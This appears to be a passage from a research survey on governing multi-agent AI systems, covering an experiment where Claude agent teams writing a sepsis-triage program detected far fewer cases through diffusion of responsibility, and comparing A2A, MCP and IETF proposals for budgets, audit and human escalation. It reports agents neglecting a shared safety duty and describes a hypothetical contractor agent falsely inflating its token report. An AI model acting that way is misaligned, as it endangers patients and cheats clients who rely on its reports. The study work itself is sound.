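Agents in a team can neglect a shared duty even when they have no competing interests. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

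One experiment compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share detected by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, found that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, in percentage points of cases caught, averaged across models, and how much of that advantage remained after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

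| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between the single agent and the team. This is a statistical association. The language model that labelled the behaviours also knew how each program had performed, which may have influenced its labels, though the researchers told it not to reason backwards from the result and to support every label with a quotation.

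The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, had an obligation to make sure the whole program was safe and permission to change any file. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. The successful norm gave one named role a duty and the power to carry it out, but included no sanction.

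On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Using a lead and a document together was again the most reliable remedy. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Paliskara and colleagues found a similar pattern among agents that worked for different researchers and shared a computing budget. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only advise the others.

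Giving one agent, the lead, sole control of the checkout did not help with the shared orders and bookings. Opus 5 teams respected the request in 47% of reruns with a lead and 46% without one. The lead could still check out before reading its messages, so nothing made it consult the others first.

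## Whether governance belongs in the protocol

In these experiments, the rules were in the agents' prompts or in software that the researchers controlled. Agents from different firms may have only a protocol in common, so some researchers want protocols to carry rules and limits too. Two 2026 papers support this by listing what current systems lack. Ye and Tan check for limits on what an agent may consume, and Kang and Diponegoro check for ways for a group of agents to make decisions together.

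### Eight frameworks compared with Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. The table shows how many of them offer each feature.

| Feature | Native | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on rounds | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Timeout | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Token limit | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit on the rate of calls | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Guardrails | 3 | 3 | 2 |
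| Agent Contract | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Ye and Tan conclude that the frameworks have operational controls but no formal governance. This conclusion depends heavily on the last row, which records whether a framework contains the design that Ye and Tan introduce in the same paper, so no existing framework could have passed.

The other rows suggest a smaller gap. A timeout limits duration, like the time term in an Agent Contract, and a token limit is one of the contract's resource limits. Ye and Tan say the frameworks still lack monetary budgets, success criteria and the conservation rule. That may be true, but the table doesn't list these features individually.

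The only partial token limit is for LangGraph, which is made by LangChain. On LangChain's forum, a user called Juyotal proposed a component that would add up the tokens used so far before each call and end the run if the total had reached its limit. It would not estimate how many tokens the call would use, so the last call could still exceed the limit. Someone replied that the gap was real and suggested a formal feature request.

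A comparison of frameworks is weak evidence for Ye and Tan's opening claim that protocols lack resource governance. The official definitions of A2A are better evidence, since they contain no field for a budget. But Ye and Tan's own remedy, software that monitors an agent from outside, requires no change to A2A or MCP.

### Five protocols scored on collective decisions

Kang and Diponegoro scored MCP, A2A, ERC-8004, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) as of June 2026. ACP had merged into A2A ten months earlier, and ANP routes messages between agents. A protocol could earn one point for partial support of a feature and two for full support, up to a total of 12.

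| Feature | What full support requires | Protocols with partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Rules for admitting and removing agents and assigning roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | Structured argument with turns, challenges and replies | ACP |
| Voting | Rounds of voting with a quorum | None |
| Dissent | Minority views stay in the recorded decision | None |
| Human escalation | Conditions and a mechanism for sending a decision to a person | None |
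| Audit | A tamper-evident log from which the decision can be reconstructed | MCP, ERC-8004 |

No protocol fully supported any feature. ACP and ERC-8004 scored 2, A2A and MCP scored 1, and ANP scored 0.

In an example from Kang and Diponegoro, five agents must decide whether a planned computer system meets compliance rules. One agent joins as a sceptic and objects that nobody has shown the system encrypts stored data. The agents cast sealed votes, and the sceptic's dissent stays on the record. If average confidence falls below 0.6, a vice-president decides. A2A or MCP could carry all these messages, but neither protocol defines what they mean.

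The scores for human escalation look too low. Kang and Diponegoro say that A2A has no mechanism for it, but they don't mention its "input required" and "authorisation required" states. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that a request for authorisation can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person.

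A2A does not specify when an agent must ask, and another agent may answer in place of a person, so A2A doesn't qualify for full support. But under Kang and Diponegoro's own rule, a protocol gets partial support if it meets some of a feature's requirements. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* even lists interactions involving people among its design principles.

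Kang and Diponegoro discuss MCP's elicitation feature, which lets a server request input from the user, but they score it as absent because it has no rule for sending a group's decision to a person when confidence is low or risk is high. The missing rule justifies withholding full support, but not partial support. They scored membership more generously, giving A2A a point for its Agent Cards even though the protocol has no way to admit or remove a member.

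The audit's scoring is also inconsistent. It gave MCP a point partly because MCP tools return structured responses, but it gave A2A no point for tasks that can hold a status, a message history and the delivered artifacts. Consistent scoring would give A2A 3 points and MCP 2. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that rating something "partial" requires judgement. Their finding that no protocol supports voting or preserves dissent doesn't depend on those ratings.

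They also exclude resource allocation from governance because they regard it as an outcome of governance decisions, and they assign payment to another layer. They would therefore give a protocol no points for putting a token budget in every message, and elaborate voting rules would not satisfy Ye and Tan. The two papers identify different gaps, so neither supports the other's conclusion.

The missing voting rules matter little for a contract between two firms, because two parties can either agree or not. Audit and human escalation matter more, since a client may need to prove what a contractor promised, and a contractor may need a person to approve an extra cost.

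### The case for keeping protocols small

A protocol could instead carry only messages and leave budgets and rules to the software at each end. Developers can implement a small protocol more quickly, and every core field has to make sense for all developers who use it. Eon's twenty specialist agents have no use for a price field because they run in the same service. Tokens are also a poor common unit for budgets, because models divide text differently and vary in price.

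Engineers raised similar doubts in July 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains standards such as HTTP. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) covers a proposed protocol for tracking context in long exchanges between agents. In a non-binding show of hands, participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38.

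According to the minutes, Mark Nottingham asked why building this into the protocol would be better than managing it at the endpoints. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of new elements that would work. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until someone had shown that agents could safely pass complicated authorisation information to one another. The same questions apply to budgets, although the proposal wasn't about them.

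MCP has already become smaller. Its developers moved tasks into an optional extension, and a participant at the meeting pointed out that the coming revision would also remove sessions. Kang and Diponegoro had cited those sessions as one reason for MCP's audit point.

Operators can also enforce limits without a standard field. Web servers commonly use their own counts to restrict how many requests a client may send in a given time. The IETF's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026), which is still a draft, would standardize how servers tell clients about these quotas, helping clients pace their requests.

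A2A's designers have taken the same approach to permissions. As AGNTCY explains, A2A defines how an agent asks for authorisation but not what that authorisation permits, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension has to define those terms.

There is less evidence that small protocols spread further. FIPA's large standard was little used, but the surveys of its history can't establish that its size was the reason. Leaving terms to each developer also creates extra work. At the IETF meeting, Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks that lack a common format, so developers have to write custom connections between them.

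*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives a different reason to state terms explicitly. An operating system can limit an ordinary program's resources without informing the program, because the program follows the same steps anyway. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so it can simplify its approach or ask for more resources when it nears a limit, but only if it knows the limit. Foster also argues that an interface for agents should specify how to request actions, which actions are allowed and under what conditions, and what resources they use.

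This is a good argument for sending a budget with the task, especially since agents in the web search experiments did better with regular updates on what they had left. But the client could send the budget just as well through a shared extension as through a field in A2A's core.

### A budget extension for A2A

AGNTCY sketches an extension in which a client declares the operation it wants, such as restarting a particular service. A budget extension could work the same way, with the client putting its terms in the message's metadata. An agent that doesn't support an extension ignores it, so the client would have to check the Agent Card before relying on the terms.

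The agent would accept by repeating the terms in its reply. To propose different terms, it could set the task to "input required". This exchange would create a record of a commitment, which A2A's "submitted" state does not. The extension could also forbid the agent from setting the task to "rejected" after accepting. An agent that then gave up would have to report a failure, which would count as a breach.

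AGNTCY adds the rule that a client's declaration may only narrow what the client was already allowed to do. Applied to budgets, this rule would let a client set a stricter limit than the contractor's owner had set, but not a looser one.

The table gives possible terms for the repair manual and shows who could enforce them.

| Field | Example | One company runs both agents | Another firm runs the contractor |
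|---|---|---|---|
| Price | At most $500 | The company controls the account that pays | The client or an escrow program pays no more than $500 |
| Deadline | Result due at 18:00 | The company can stop the agent at 18:00 | The client can see that the result is late and withhold payment, but can't stop the work |
| Tokens | At most 2 million | The company can refuse the next call to the model | Only the contractor can enforce the limit |
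| Subcontracts | Their budgets must fit within this one | A shared ledger can refuse an allocation that is too large | Only the contractor can enforce the limit |
| Result | Every chapter translated, using the client's glossary | The company checks the file | The client or an independent evaluator checks the file |
| Confidentiality | No copies to anyone else | The company can block outgoing messages | The client may find out only after a leak |

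The extension would also need an identifier for the contract and one for any larger contract it belongs to, because an A2A task has no field for its parent. It would have to state the unit and number of decimal places for each amount, to avoid the confusion between dollars and cents in AP2's documentation.

The table weakens the case for a token field in the protocol. A company that runs both agents can meter tokens without one, and a client whose contractor is run by another firm can't enforce a token limit because it can't verify that the contractor stayed within it. The field could still help the contractor plan.

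Between firms, a maximum price gives the client most of the protection it wants against overcharging. If a contractor charges $10 per million tokens, up to a total of $20, and uses 1.2 million tokens but reports 1.9 million, the client pays $19 instead of $12 and can't tell that the report is false. The maximum doesn't prevent the false report, but it limits the overcharge to $8. A fixed price would remove the reason to lie about tokens, but the contractor might then save money by doing careless work, so the client would still have to check the result.

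A client could meter the tokens used by a contractor from another firm by paying for them through the client's own capped account with a model provider. The contractor would then have to send its prompts through an account the client controls, which could reveal the methods that A2A's opacity is meant to protect.

Budgets for subcontractors are difficult for a similar reason, which *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) makes explicit. The paper proposes a signed record of what an agent may do and spend, and a ledger that reserves money before each action. If the agent can't tell whether an action took effect, the ledger counts the money as spent.

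Schrock's guarantee that delegated budgets stay within the original budget holds only if every participant uses the same ledger. Suppose a contractor with $500 promises $300 to each of two subcontractors. A shared ledger would reject the second promise. If each subcontractor's firm kept its own ledger, both promises would be accepted, because each ledger would show only $300 committed out of $500. Independent firms could follow the conservation rule across a chain of contracts, but they would have to agree on who keeps the ledger.

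### Proposals to add budgets and permissions

Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension by the company Identity Machines that can check a task's purpose and budget before an agent accepts it. If governance includes budgets, this extension contradicts Kang and Diponegoro's claim that nobody had proposed or built a governance extension for A2A.

Other extensions cover single terms. The payment extension in ampersend's software carries a price and a time limit, but the limit is on the payment offer, not the work. *Latency Extension for A2A* (Kamp, 2025) presents a way for agents to state how quickly they respond. Twilio, a communications company, built it to help choose agents for voice calls. protoAgent's *cost-v1* makes an agent report its tokens, running time and estimated cost when a task ends. protoAgent's developers wanted measurements because agents overstate their own confidence.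 The report comes too late to limit spending, and a client from another firm would have to trust it.

Other proposals would work outside A2A. *The Delegation HTTP Authentication Scheme for Request-Bound Authority* (McGraw, 2026) would let a web server demand proof that an agent's principal has authorised it to spend up to a certain amount. If the proof is missing or invalid, the server refuses to start work and tells the agent what it needs. This protects the contractor, which otherwise can't be sure the client's agent has permission to pay.

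McGraw's proposal has moved toward separate layers. The June version, *The Budget HTTP Authentication Scheme and 427 Budget Required Status Code*, was built around budgets and a new error code. By September, McGraw had replaced this with a general way to demand proof of authority, no longer relied on the new code, and said a working group could move the budget part to a separate document.

Hood (2026) takes the opposite approach, proposing a new protocol for agent traffic that includes ways to signal and enforce resource budgets. Every agent on the protocol would share a common format, but developers would have to adopt the protocol first.

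For payments, ravyg (2026) proposed adding an optional spending limit to AP2's record of what a user wants to buy. AP2's current version, 0.2, includes a budget among its limits.

| Proposal | Form | Latest version and status |
|---|---|---|
| Schrock | Signed budgets with a shared ledger | Individual IETF draft, 9 September 2026, intended as experimental |
| McGraw | Proof of authority to spend, sent over HTTP | Individual IETF draft, 10 September 2026, intended as a standard |
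| Hood | New protocol with budgets built in | Independent submission, 26 May 2026, intended as informational |
| protoAgent | A2A extension that reports costs | Published by its developers |
| AGNTCY | A2A extension that declares an operation, and a permission tied to one task | Under discussion in August 2026, with neither part available yet |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and the draft expires after six months unless its author updates it. No working group had adopted Schrock's or McGraw's draft in the versions listed, so neither had official backing as a standard.

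Under the A2A Project's *Extensions in A2A*, anyone may propose an official extension, but they have to explain why the core protocol can't do the job. An A2A maintainer must then sponsor the proposal before it can become experimental. In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro counted four official example extensions, none of which dealt with governance.

Schrock, McGraw and AGNTCY all focus on what an agent may spend or do, rather than on what it owes if it fails. A client whose translation arrives late would still need a separate agreement on compensation. WS-Agreement could already express such an agreement in 2007.
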